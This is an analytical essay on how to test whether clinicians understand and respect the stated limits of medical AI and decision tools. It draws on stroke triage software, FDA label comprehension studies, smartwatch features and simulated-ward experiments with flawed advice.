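In the first row, nearly 99% of the unflagged scans had no blockage in the carotid or M1, which could reassure a doctor. But 94% of all the scans had none, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 94% of them. The chance of such a blockage was 5.7% across all scans and 1.3% when the software didn't flag one. That difference is useful, but the 1.3% amounted to 48 patients in a year, nearly one a week. Neither row includes blockages in other arteries, such as the basilar.

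These figures are averages, and a patient the doctor is worried about usually has a higher risk than average. Suppose a patient cannot speak or move his right arm, and the doctor puts the chance of a carotid or M1 blockage at 40%. Among 1,000 such patients, 400 would have a blockage, and at the sensitivity found in Charlotte (78.2%) the software would miss about 87 of them. It would correctly leave about 582 of the other 600 unflagged. About 13% of the unflagged patients (87 of 669) would therefore have a blockage. This calculation assumes that the software works equally well in such patients, which it may not. Still, a doctor who remembers the product's average figure of 99% could underestimate this patient's risk by a factor of ten.

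Karamchandani and colleagues rightly concluded that doctors should still examine the scan carefully when no alert arrives. They were less cautious about alerts, writing that the software gave "high confidence for ruling in" a blockage, although 109 of its 281 alerts (39%) were false by their own count. Some of those scans showed other problems, such as a narrowed artery, so the alerts may still have been useful. But ruling in a blockage is a diagnosis, which the FDA had excluded. If researchers who have just measured the software's errors can mistake triage for diagnosis, a tired doctor on a night shift can too.

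How much reassurance an unflagged scan offers also depends on the product. Staff at a hospital in San Jose, California, ran two products on the same patients. According to *DUEL Study published in AJNR*, a blog post by RapidAI, which makes one of them, 147 of 1,523 scans showed a blockage or severe narrowing in the carotid or M1. RapidAI's product missed three of these and Viz.ai's missed 39. Given the specificities the company reports, about one in 430 scans left unflagged by RapidAI's product would have shown such a problem, compared with one in 33 for Viz.ai's.

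RapidAI has an obvious interest in publicising this result. The hospital also counted severe narrowing, which the Charlotte study did not, and it did not count M2. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* (2026) lists RapidAI among systems that are substantially less sensitive to blockages further along the arteries. Even if the true difference is much smaller, a doctor who works at two hospitals could have good reason to worry more when no alert arrives at one than at the other.

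No alert can also mean that the software has not analysed the scan. ContaCT excluded incomplete or poor-quality scans, and across the two hospitals in the Kunst study, 99 of 1,346 scans (7%) had no result. If a product shows doctors only its alerts, the lack of an alert for such scans is as ambiguous as the lack of a stall warning was on flight 447.

Some evidence suggests that doctors do not always defer to a negative result. In *CATalyze-AI* (2026), a study of software meant to speed up referrals for thrombectomy, the software rated 54 patients' CT angiograms as unlikely to show a blockage. Fourteen of these patients (26%) had a thrombectomy anyway, so their doctors evidently did not treat the rating as final. These were selected patients, though, and the figures do not show whether any of the other 40 missed out on treatment because a doctor trusted the software too much.

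### What clinicians say they need to know

Researchers in the Netherlands asked clinicians what information they wanted about AI advice. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight people who develop AI for health care or help introduce it. They also showed everyone three ways of documenting the same model: a short summary for developers, a label for clinicians modelled on drug fact boxes, and a checklist for research papers.

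The clinicians mainly wanted to know whether the patient in front of them resembled the patients in the training data. They asked where those patients came from, how many there were and whom the developers had left out. One gave the example of a model that does not apply to pregnant women or people with a body mass index over 30, and added that "you lose sight of that when you're working in practice". This clinician expected to forget to apply the restriction despite knowing it, much like the pilots whose knowledge Sarter and Woods called inert.

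Both groups wanted the tool's limits stated explicitly. The AI experts complained that developers often write the limitations section too vaguely, and admitted that developers without clinical training struggle to judge which limitations matter. They thought the safest solution was to build the limits into the software, so that it would not make a prediction for a patient outside its scope.

The clinicians were divided about this. Some thought they could judge the scope for themselves. One said that interpreting an age limit should be left to the clinician, because some people in their sixties function like people over 70 or even 80, while a 72-year-old may be in better shape than his age suggests. Some also worried that on-screen warnings would become tiresome and that nobody would read the disclaimers.

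Whether the clinician is right about the 72-year-old depends on why the limit exists. If the developers chose an age of 70 as a rough substitute for frailty, a doctor who has examined the patient has information that the software lacks. If they chose it because they had no data on anyone older, the patient's fitness does not make up for the missing data, although it may make the prediction more plausible. An instruction such as "under 70 only" does not show which reason applies. Clinicians may have asked so many questions about the training data because the answers would help them work out the reason for a limit.

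The researchers invited 26 clinicians but interviewed only eight, who cannot represent the profession. All eight worked in Dutch specialist hospitals, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Mingels and colleagues also thought that many of them did not understand AI well enough to explain fully what they needed. The researchers recorded what clinicians wanted, but did not test whether they knew what any particular tool was for. Still, the interviews give reason to doubt that doctors would welcome software that enforces its own limits.

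### The case for going beyond the label

A doctor who uses a product outside its stated purpose may be doing so knowingly. US law leaves doctors free to use a legally marketed device for conditions that its label does not mention. Medicine depends on similar freedom with drugs. *Ethical considerations in AI for child health* notes that such "off-label" prescribing is common in paediatrics, because manufacturers have fewer authorised medicines for children and the law restricts trials on them. A paediatrician who refused to prescribe off-label would leave some children without treatment. The article also acknowledges that off-label prescribing brings more uncertainty about whether the drug will work and a higher risk of side effects.

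Health professionals disagree about whether this reasoning extends to AI. A pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (2025), asked for views on a proposed rule that they should use an AI system only for the purpose its makers designed it for. Some respondents thought the rule could stifle innovation, and one mentioned doctors who prescribe diabetes drugs for weight loss. Another suggested allowing other uses with ethical approval. Others argued that the designed use is the one most likely to have been evaluated and found safe.

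In the stroke example, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose an emergency doctor in a small hospital receives an alert when no neuroradiologist is available, and starts arranging an ambulance to a thrombectomy centre before anyone has looked at the full-quality images. ContaCT's authorisation doesn't cover this, but if she knows that about four in ten alerts are false, she can reasonably decide to risk having to cancel the ambulance rather than lose an hour. If instead no alert arrives and she tells the centre not to expect the patient with the paralysed arm, she is also using the software outside its authorisation. That decision is far harder to defend, because the patient still has a 13% chance of a blockage.

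Counting the times clinicians use a tool outside its label would not measure how many of them misunderstand the tool. Some of those uses are informed decisions, and a clinician who is wrong about what the label allows can stay within it by luck.

The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it appears. A doctor who prescribes off-label can often consult trials or published experience of the same use and watch how the patient responds, but the user of a decision aid may not know that she has left its scope. Mingels and colleagues mention INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning after curative treatment. They report that using it to help choose a patient's first treatment led to inadequate recommendations, a mistake much like using the starting-dose calculator on the fourth day. Their source is a review of web-based tools, which is weak evidence that any patient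 was harmed, but it does suggest that professionals can use a tool for the wrong purpose without realizing it.

### Chatbots with no stated scope

General-purpose chatbots present a different difficulty because they may have no medical label to misunderstand. Clinicians already use them. Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, cite a survey of 1,000 British general practitioners (GPs) in which a fifth reported using generative AI in their clinical work. Their uses included writing notes and considering which conditions might explain a patient's symptoms.

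Psychiatrists in South Korea describe similar changes. Kim, An and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, analysed answers from 311 psychiatrists and trainees to open-ended questions sent out in late 2025. Some described using chatbots themselves, and others described patients who did. The respondents thought chatbots could possibly supplement care but did not accept them as a replacement for a human therapist. The researchers concluded that the main question is how to limit and supervise a technology that psychiatrists will encounter anyway. Neither study shows how many of these clinicians misjudge what a chatbot can do.

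The Korean psychiatrists' boundary is a limit on the chatbot's role, like the FDA's distinction between triage and diagnosis. It does not specify which patients and questions the advice is good enough for. A stroke doctor can look up the sensitivity of Viz.ai's product, but a GP who asks a chatbot about chest pain may have no comparable figure for the version she is using or the way she phrased the question. She cannot tell from a general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes whether it makes more of them with chest pain than with rashes. She has to learn what it is good for from her own experience, which corrects wrong expectations only slowly.

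The same text box is also used for very different tasks. If the GP asks the chatbot to tidy up a referral letter, she can check the result against what she remembers of the consultation. If she then asks what might explain the patient's breathlessness, she gets an equally fluent answer that she may have no quick way to check. Nothing on the screen marks the change. If the answer leaves out a clot in the lung, she is in the same position as the stroke doctor with an unflagged scan, except that nobody has calculated how often such an omission is a mistake.

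An explanation would help only up to a point. Cooper and colleagues interviewed 20 health professionals about a proposed tool for treating patients with several long-term conditions. The participants wanted to see the reasons for a recommendation so that an experienced clinician could make the final decision. Reasons can expose a bad recommendation, but a chatbot can produce plausible reasons for its answer to almost any question, including one on which nobody has tested it.

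When the patient used the chatbot, the clinician has even less information about what the output was for. Kim and colleagues found that a chatbot's interpretation sometimes competes with the psychiatrist's during a consultation. The psychiatrist may hear only the chatbot's conclusion, without knowing what the patient asked or left out, and so cannot tell whether it was general information or a response to a detailed account of the patient's symptoms.

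A clinician's understanding of a tool is also hard to test when the tool has no stated scope. An examiner can ask a stroke doctor whether an unflagged scan rules out a blockage and check the answer against the FDA's letter. But before testing the GP on her chatbot, someone would have to establish which questions it answers well enough to rely on.

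## How do you test whether a written restriction is understood?

The most developed method comes from nonprescription drugs. Someone who buys a drug off the shelf has only the label, and no doctor, to explain who should avoid it. The FDA therefore sometimes requires the manufacturer to run a *label comprehension study*, in which members of the public read the proposed label and answer questions about it. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), explains how to run one. The same method could measure the share of users who misunderstand a stated limit, which is the figure missing from the stroke software story.

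### Running the study

Researchers first choose which messages to test. A drug label contains dozens of statements, but the study needs to cover only those that matter most for safe use, such as what the drug treats, how much to take, who must not take it and when to stop. The primary messages are those that would do the most harm if misunderstood.

Each primary message then gets a *comprehension target*, the share of participants who must interpret it correctly. The guidance prescribes no figure, because the target should depend on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. The researchers have to set the target before the study starts. Otherwise a manufacturer could see a result of 78% and then choose a target of 75%.

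Participants should resemble the people who might pick up the box, including people who read poorly. The guidance recommends identifying poor readers with a short reading test, because education level is a poor measure of reading ability. In a study of a naloxone label described below, 72% of the adults with low literacy had at least finished high school.

The interviewer asks participants to apply the label to a described person. In one of the guidance's examples, John has diabetes and would like to take Drug X. Participants say whether it is okay or not okay for him to take it, and the interviewer then asks, "Why did you say that?"

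The second question asks for an explanation because people can guess the answer to the first. If 70% of participants understand a warning label and the rest guess between two answers, about 85% will answer correctly. Explanations expose most of the lucky guesses, as well as right answers based on wrong beliefs. The way people word those mistakes may suggest how to fix the label.

A question should not give away its own answer or the answer to the next one. The guidance warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice option, since people who don't know the answer tend to pick it as the responsible choice. Participants can look at the label throughout, so the study tests whether they can find and use the information, not whether they will remember it later.

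### Why 90% can pass or fail

Suppose the target is 85% correct answers, and 90% of participants answer correctly. Whether the label passes depends on how many people took part. A sample can do better than the population by luck, so the FDA recommends calculating a 95% confidence interval, the range of true comprehension rates reasonably compatible with the result. The label passes only if the lower end of that range is above the target.

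| Correct answers | Share correct | Lower end of 95% interval | Meets a target of 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.4% | No |
| 93 of 100 | 93% | 86.1% | Yes |
| 270 of 300 | 90% | 86.0% | Yes |

These figures use the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method, which suits small samples and high scores.

The rule makes it hard for a mediocre label to pass by chance, but a good label can still fail by chance. If 90% of potential buyers understand the message, a study of 100 people would meet the 85% target only about one time in five, and a study of 300 about seven times in ten. The guidance recommends a sample large enough to give an adequate label an 80% to 90% chance of passing. An 80% chance requires roughly 385 people if the true rate is 90%, but only about 85 if it is 95%, so rewriting a confusing sentence may save more money than any change to the study.

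A study is harder to pass when it tests several primary messages, because it should normally succeed on all of them. If four messages each have an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that all four pass is 41%. The results are probably not independent, since a careful reader tends to get everything right, but a manufacturer still has good reason to keep the list short.

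### The naloxone label

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose. In 2018 Americans still needed a prescription for it, and manufacturers told the FDA that the cost and trouble of consumer studies discouraged them from applying to sell it without one. So the agency wrote a model label itself and paid contractors to test it. The FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* reports the results of that test on 710 participants, of whom 430 were opioid users or their friends and relatives, 140 were teenagers and 140 were other adults. A third of all participants had low literacy.

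The label gave five steps: check the person, give a dose, call 911, repeat the dose if necessary, and stay until help arrives. Each participant read it, imagined using the drug on a friend, and said aloud what they would do. An interviewer then asked about other people in invented emergencies. The targets were 90% for calling 911 immediately, 85% for each other step and for the first three steps together, and 80% for knowing what the drug is for and for recognising an overdose.

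Six of the eight primary messages met their targets. The message to call 911 immediately narrowly missed its target. It needed 655 correct answers and got 641 (90.3%, with the lower end of the interval at 87.9%). The first three steps taken together also fell short, at 81.1%, mostly because of the 911 step.

The explanations are more useful than the score. Of the 69 people who got the 911 step wrong, 25 never mentioned calling, and 44 would have called only after seeing whether the friend woke up. Those 44 had missed the word "immediately", which matters because naloxone can wear off before the opioid does. Most of them would probably have passed a question that just asked whether to call 911.

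The reviewers approved the label anyway. They pointed out that the scoring had been strict. By their count, 22 of the 69 mentioned 911 in answer to later questions, and counting them as correct would have lifted the label over its target. But the message under test was to call immediately, and a later mention of 911 does not show that a participant understood that. The reviewers also suggested that a lower end of 88%, which the study had just produced, might be acceptable for a life-saving drug. Moving a target to match the result defeats the purpose of setting it in advance. The approval itself is easier to defend, because the alternative was to keep naloxone behind a prescription while people were dying for lack of it.

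How answers are scored matters at least as much as the target. The study counted "acceptable" answers along with correct ones. When asked what the drug is for, 96.5% of participants gave a correct or acceptable answer, but only 60.1% gave a strictly correct one. If only strictly correct answers had counted, three of the eight messages would have met their targets. A report that 95% of users understood a restriction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which answers the scorers accepted.

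The average also does not show a large gap by literacy: 94.7% of people with normal literacy understood the 911 step, compared with 81.4% of those with low literacy. Some wrong answers may not have been misunderstandings. One reviewer suggested that people might hesitate to call 911 for fear of getting into trouble, in which case clearer wording would not help.

According to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, the US Chamber of Commerce argues that the FDA's requirements for these studies are not always clear or consistently applied. The Chamber represents companies that would like approval to be easier, but the FDA approved a label that missed two targets, which gives the complaint some support. A November 2025 law requires new guidance, which the FDA has discussed with industry, so the details of the method may change.

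### Applying the restriction to oneself

A person with mild diabetes can understand that diabetics should not take a drug and still take it, perhaps because she thinks the warning doesn't apply to mild cases. The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) describes a separate test for this. Participants read the label and decide whether the drug is suitable for them. The researchers ask about their medical history only afterwards, because asking earlier would hint at what to look for. The researchers may also need a physical examination or a laboratory test to establish whether the drug is suitable for a participant.

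Suppose 300 people take part in such a study, 60 of them diabetics who should not use the drug:

| | Drug is suitable | Drug is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to take it | 228 | 18 |
| Chose not to take it | 12 | 42 |

Overall, 270 of the 300 chose correctly, the same 90% that met the target earlier, but only 42 of the 60 diabetics (70%) did. The guidance allows either figure as the main result, depending on which mistake is more worrying, as long as the researchers choose before the study starts. For a scope restriction, the subgroup figure usually matters more, because most patients are within scope and a clinician who has never heard of the restriction will still be right about most of them.

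The guidance also allows sensible exceptions. If a drug is for people of 55 and over, a participant who is 54 may count as correct if she knows the limit and explains that her birthday is next month. The Dutch clinician who wanted to judge for himself whether an age limit suited a 72-year-old was asking for similar latitude. Researchers should normally define such exceptions in advance, so that they don't excuse every mistake.

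Some restrictions may be too hard for buyers to apply from a label alone. Under the FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024), a company may sell certain drugs without a prescription if it adds a further condition that ensures people choose or use them correctly. This resembles requiring the patient's age before the dose calculator shows a figure.

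### Two features on a watch

Automated advice has already gone through similar tests. In August 2018, Apple asked the FDA to authorise two watch features that check for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Consumers would use them without a doctor, much as they use nonprescription drugs.

To use the ECG app, the wearer holds a finger on the watch for 30 seconds while it records the heart's electrical signal. The app then reports a normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation or an inconclusive result. Its listed limitations include "It cannot detect heart attacks." This matters because a person can have a heart attack while the rhythm stays regular. Someone with chest pain who sees a normal result might decide to stay at home, much as a doctor might check an unflagged scan less carefully.

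Apple's validation study tested 17 people with diagnosed atrial fibrillation, 17 people aged 22 to 64 without it, and 16 people aged 65 or over without it. The testers classed a task as critical if misunderstanding the app's output or limits might lead a user not to seek medical care. Including people with the diagnosis was a good choice because the list of limitations also excludes them. The FDA's summary, reproduced by Innolitics, includes no scores for any group, so the public record does not show how many of the 50 understood that the app cannot detect a heart attack.

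The second feature, the irregular-rhythm notification, works in the background. About every four hours, if the wearer is still enough, the watch records a minute of pulse data. It sends a notification when five of six successive recordings within 48 hours look irregular. If no notification arrives, the rhythm may be normal, the irregular spells may have fallen between recordings, or the watch may have failed to get a good reading. Apple's *Instructions for Use* therefore warn that the lack of a notification does not rule out disease.

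The FDA's summary for this feature does include results, which Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature* reproduces. Thirty-seven people took part, 16 worried about their heart rhythm and 21 with only a passing interest. They set up the app in a simulated home, waited about an hour to forget some of what they had read, and then took a half-hour test. Thirty-six indicated that the lack of a notification would not affect their medical decisions. All 35 participants counted in the other result received a notification and indicated they would not reduce their care if they had acute symptoms. The summary does not explain what happened to the other two.

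These scores are excellent, but they measure how participants predicted they would act, not whether they understood the restriction. The FDA's guidance for drug labels rules out questions about intended behaviour. People can't reliably predict how they will act when their chest feels tight at night, and hardly anyone will tell a researcher that they would ignore acute symptoms. A participant could also give the desired answer without understanding the restriction, for example because she never trusts gadgets. A comprehension question would have described a woman whose watch had given no alerts all week, and asked what that meant about her heart and why.

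When the FDA (2018) authorised the notification feature, it listed "misinterpretation and/or over-reliance on device output" among the risks to health and set special controls, which are requirements for every device of the same type. Testing must demonstrate that people can use the device correctly after reading only the labelling, that they can interpret its output, and that they understand when to seek medical care. The ECG app has the same controls. The stroke software's rules did not require manufacturers to check users' understanding, perhaps because the FDA expected specialists to know what they were using. The controls for both watch features require a manufacturer to demonstrate that "the user" understands, but they do not specify how many users must.

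### What 37 people can establish

The rule for drug labels shows roughly how much such small studies can prove. The table assumes perfect scores for the ECG app because the real ones are not public.

| Result | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|
| ECG app, group of 16, if all were correct | 79.4% |
| ECG app, group of 17, if all were correct | 80.5% |
| ECG app, all 50, if all were correct | 92.9% |
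| Notification feature, 36 of 37 | 85.8% |
| Notification feature, 35 of 35 | just under 90% |

A result of 36 out of 37 would just meet a target of 85%, but it is compatible with one user in seven letting a silent watch affect their medical decisions. The 35 perfect answers narrowly miss a target of 90%, which requires at least 36 participants with no mistakes. If the two missing participants counted as failures, the lower end of the confidence interval would drop to 81.8%. No group of 16 or 17 could have met a target of 85%, even with no mistakes. These calculations also assume that the participants were a random sample of future users, which volunteers in a simulated home are not.

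Small studies are much better at discovering misunderstandings than at showing that nearly everyone understands. If 10% of users share a particular false belief, there is an 83% chance that at least one of 17 participants holds it, and a 98% chance with 37 participants. An attentive interviewer who hears it once can have the screen or the wording changed before the product goes on sale. So it makes sense for a maker to find and fix problems in several small rounds, then run one large study if it wants to claim that nearly everyone understands.

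### Four questions for the dose calculator

The same method can work for professionals, with some changes. The users of the antibiotic calculator, which its maker validated only for adults, can all read well, so the sample needs varied experience more than varied literacy. It should include newly qualified doctors, temporary staff and the nurses who see the calculator's results in the patient's record. Participants should answer without the user guide, ideally some days after they last saw it, because nobody will have it open at the bedside.

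| Question | Correct answer | Answer that reveals a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Shah is treating a twelve-year-old who weighs 41 kilograms. Is it okay or not okay for her to rely on the calculator's dose? Why? | Not okay, because the maker validated it only for adults | "Not okay, because 41 kilograms is too light" |
| Mr Lewis, aged 58, has been taking the antibiotic for four days. Is it okay or not okay for Dr Shah to use the calculator to decide whether to change his dose? Why? | Not okay, because it calculates only a starting dose | "Not okay, unless she repeats the blood test first" |
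| The calculator shows a dose for Ms Grant, aged 35, with no red warning. What does the lack of a warning tell Dr Shah? | Only that the dose is below a fixed limit for adults | "That the dose is safe for Ms Grant" |
| Mr Osei, aged 44, is about to start the antibiotic. Is it okay or not okay for Dr Shah to use the calculator for his first dose? Why? | Okay, because he is an adult starting treatment | "Not okay, because doctors shouldn't rely on software" |

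The first question needs to include "why" because a doctor who thinks the problem is the child's weight would answer correctly but still trust the calculator for a fourteen-year-old who weighs 70 kilograms. The fourth question is a control. Without it, a participant could get every yes-or-no question right by always answering "not okay", and a hospital might mistake general suspicion of software for knowledge of the calculator's limits. The tester should vary the order of the questions so that the twelve-year-old doesn't always alert people to age before they reach the other patients.

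Writing the answer key can expose a bad restriction before anyone takes the test. If the user guide does not define "adult", for example, no answer about a seventeen-year-old can count as correct, and the maker has to fix the guide first. The same exercise would have shown that ContaCT's statement of intended use lacked a list of arteries.

If the maker set a target of 90% for the question about the child, it would need to test hundreds of clinicians to have a good chance of meeting it. A single hospital has an easier task because it can test everyone who will use the calculator instead of estimating from a sample. If all 40 of its doctors who will use the calculator take the test, the hospital knows which of them answered wrongly and can talk to them. It would have to repeat the test as staff change.

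### What a good score leaves open

The FDA states in its guidance that data from label comprehension studies do not predict how consumers will behave. It gives a similar warning about self-selection, because a person who correctly decides that a drug suits her may never take it, or may take it wrongly. The agency recommends a separate study of actual use when a manufacturer needs to know what people will do.

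The caveat applies equally to professionals. A doctor who thinks the calculator covers children would fail the question about the twelve-year-old. A doctor who knows the limit but is too busy to apply it would answer correctly, and only a test of what she does at work could catch her mistake. A poor score is therefore more conclusive than a good one, because a doctor who does not know about a restriction can follow it only by luck.

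## How do you test whether operators respect a restriction at work?

To respect the antibiotic calculator's "adults only" restriction at work, a doctor has to remember it, notice that the patient is twelve, connect the two facts, and then discard a ready-made dose and work out another. She can skip most of these steps when answering a written question about whether she may rely on the dose, because the question mentions the child's age and the calculator together. On the ward, nothing prompts her to check. Checking also takes much longer than accepting the dose, so the busier she is, the more tempted she will be to accept it.

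Research on drivers describes a similar gap between knowing a limit and applying it. *From Concept to Action* (2024) distinguishes a driver's general mental model, what they have learned about the car and its limits, from the applied model that guides them in a particular situation, and notes that the two may not match. People also break restrictions on purpose. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, imagine a driver who answers a text message while using a system that requires constant attention. The driver may think the car is in a more automated mode, or may know which mode is active and decide that the message matters more, but the behaviour would look the same to a passenger.

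### Asking questions during the task

The simplest method is to pause a simulation at a quiet moment and ask the operator a question, as Sarter and Woods did with their probes. In a simulated ward, the tester might ask a doctor what the lack of a red warning means for the patient in bed four. Her answer shows whether she can apply her knowledge to the patient in front of her. But it can overstate how well she would do at work, where she would have less time to think.

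Asking about a restriction can also remind operators of it. When Sarter and Woods asked directly about disconnecting the autothrottle, three pilots realised that they had left out that step. A general reminder that the software makes mistakes may have some effect too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and warnings reduced how much of its bias they picked up. A doctor who has just been asked about the calculator's limits is likely to be more careful with the next patient.

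Testers can avoid pointed questions by asking people to think aloud as they work. But *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) points out that talking adds mental load and can change how a person approaches the task.

### Freezing the display

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is a more disciplined form of questioning. The tester stops the simulation without notice and blanks the screens, and the participant answers from memory. The questions cover what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For the calculator, the tester might ask how old the patient is, whether the dose on the screen was for a whole day, and whether a higher weight would set off the warning.

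*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, identified 38 tools for measuring how well people understand a changing situation. SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, although users found it awkward. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, consider it impractical for brief trials because freezing the task would disrupt them. They used a self-rating questionnaire instead, but they cite a comparison in which such ratings were more closely related to confidence, while SAGAT measured the accuracy of what people knew. This is a serious weakness in a test of scope, because a doctor who is sure that the calculator covers children would rate her awareness highly even if it doesn't.

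SAGAT can underestimate or overestimate a doctor's awareness of a restriction. A doctor who cannot recall the patient's age may know that it is on the chart and have been about to look. Another may recall the age correctly but never have connected it with the restriction. How much a freeze alerts the doctor to the purpose of the test depends on the wording of the questions. "How old is the patient?" reveals little among nine other questions about weight, allergies and blood results, but "Does the calculator cover this patient?" makes the purpose clear.

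### Recording gaze and response times

An eye tracker can record what a person looks at without asking them questions. Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021), in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, analysed 103 publications and found that all three fields use eye tracking. They warn that a glance at a mode display does not show that the person was aware of the mode, let alone of what it meant for them.

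Nagendran and colleagues tracked the eyes of 19 intensive care doctors who received safe and unsafe advice from an invented AI system. The doctors' eyes came to rest on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. But the researchers found no clear relationship between how much a doctor looked at the screen and how far the advice changed the prescription, although with only 19 doctors they could have missed one.

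These recordings came from a larger experiment, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). After unsafe advice, the doctors did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more than after safe advice. This matters for scope restrictions because the fact that puts a patient out of scope is often on the chart. A doctor can study the calculator's screen for a minute without finding out that the patient is twelve. A more useful measure is whether she looked at the patient's age before ordering the dose. If she didn't, and had no other way of knowing it, she cannot have applied the restriction, though she may still have forgotten the restriction even if she did look.

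Response times are harder to interpret. A doctor who takes 40 seconds over a child's dose and 15 over an adult's may doubt the calculator, or may find children's doses difficult. Neither measure involves questioning participants, but they know that somebody is watching. The intensive care doctors wore tracking glasses wired to a laptop in a backpack, and the equipment produced usable recordings for only half of them.

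### Planting out-of-scope cases

The most direct test is to put an out-of-scope patient among ordinary ones, without telling the doctor, and record what she orders. This measures the behaviour that the restriction is supposed to control, without alerting her by asking about it. The calculator's advice for that patient has to look ordinary, because an absurd dose can also alert her, and she may reject it without considering the restriction.

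One way to test this is to write matched pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's age. Both patients weigh 41 kilograms and have the same blood result and infection, but one is a small adult and the other is twelve. The calculator gives both the same dose, so any consistent difference in how doctors treat that dose must come from the age. Each doctor should see only one case from a pair, because the resemblance would hint at what is being tested.

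A tester who plants the cases also knows which ones should have made the doctor stop. Studies of naturally occurring errors lack this advantage. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which cardiologists working with an AI system reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, and it reports that the cardiologists usually caught fabrications. But the 6.5% leaves out any fabrication they missed, because it comes from their own reports.

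### How the average hides the failure

Suppose a hospital tests ten doctors. Each sees two children and eight adults who are starting the antibiotic, and the calculator shows a dose for every patient.

| Cases | Followed the advice | Did not follow it | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 in scope | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| 20 out of scope | 12 | 8 | 60% |

The failure doesn't show in the overall rate at which the doctors followed the calculator, 84 of 100 cases, which could look like a healthy mixture of trust and caution. It doesn't show in the number of correct decisions either, as in the self-selection example. The doctors made 80 correct decisions, the same number as if they had followed every dose.

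The failure appears only when the tester separates the two rows. Doctors relied on the calculator for 60% of the children, for whom they should never have relied on it. They did treat children differently from adults, and a measure from signal detection theory called *d′* ("d-prime") expresses how well they told the two apart:

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.60) = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, and 90% lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so z(0.90) is 1.28.

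The measure assumes that every case gives the doctor some impression of how suitable the calculator is. This impression varies from case to case but is stronger on average for adults, and she follows the advice whenever the impression passes her threshold. d′ is the distance between the average impressions for in-scope and out-of-scope cases. When d′ is zero, the restriction makes no difference to her. When it is 1.03, if she saw one case of each kind and had to pick the suitable one, she would be right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 77% figure assumes that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width.

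Unlike a simple difference in percentages, d′ separates knowledge of the scope from general suspicion. Suppose that after a stern email about software errors, the same doctors follow the advice for 60% of adults and 22% of children. Fewer children get the adult dose, but d′ is still 1.03. The doctors have become warier of the calculator without getting better at recognising which patients it is for. A hospital needs both d′ and the 22%, because the 22% shows how many children are still at risk.

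Twenty out-of-scope cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for d′ here runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.7, and even that assumes the cases are independent, although each doctor contributed ten. The total also doesn't show how the doctors differed. Twelve failures in 20 could mean that six doctors followed the advice for both children and four for neither, in which case the hospital should find out what those six believe. It could also mean that nearly everyone failed about half the time, and then the hospital should look for a cause in the work itself.

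### What experiments with flawed advice have found

An early large example is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two of the nine descriptions came without an AI prediction, as a baseline. Diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above that baseline with predictions and explanations from a standard model, but fell 11.3 points below it with a systematically biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions, but Jabbour and colleagues found that these did not undo the harm from the biased model.

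*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a reader study by Dratsch and colleagues with an even larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

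Festor and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result in 2025. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a paper chart, a nurse played by a researcher, and a screen showing AI advice. Each doctor prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis. Two of the six recommendations were dangerously high or low. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if the system were about to carry them out automatically, and 29% of the safe ones. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.5. The nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to argue for the unsafe advice, and two junior doctors gave in.

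The study's abstract puts the first figure at 92%, which includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. That is a fair way to count safe outcomes, but the 29% excludes these requests, which doctors also made after 36% of the safe recommendations. So the 83% is the better figure to compare with the 29%.

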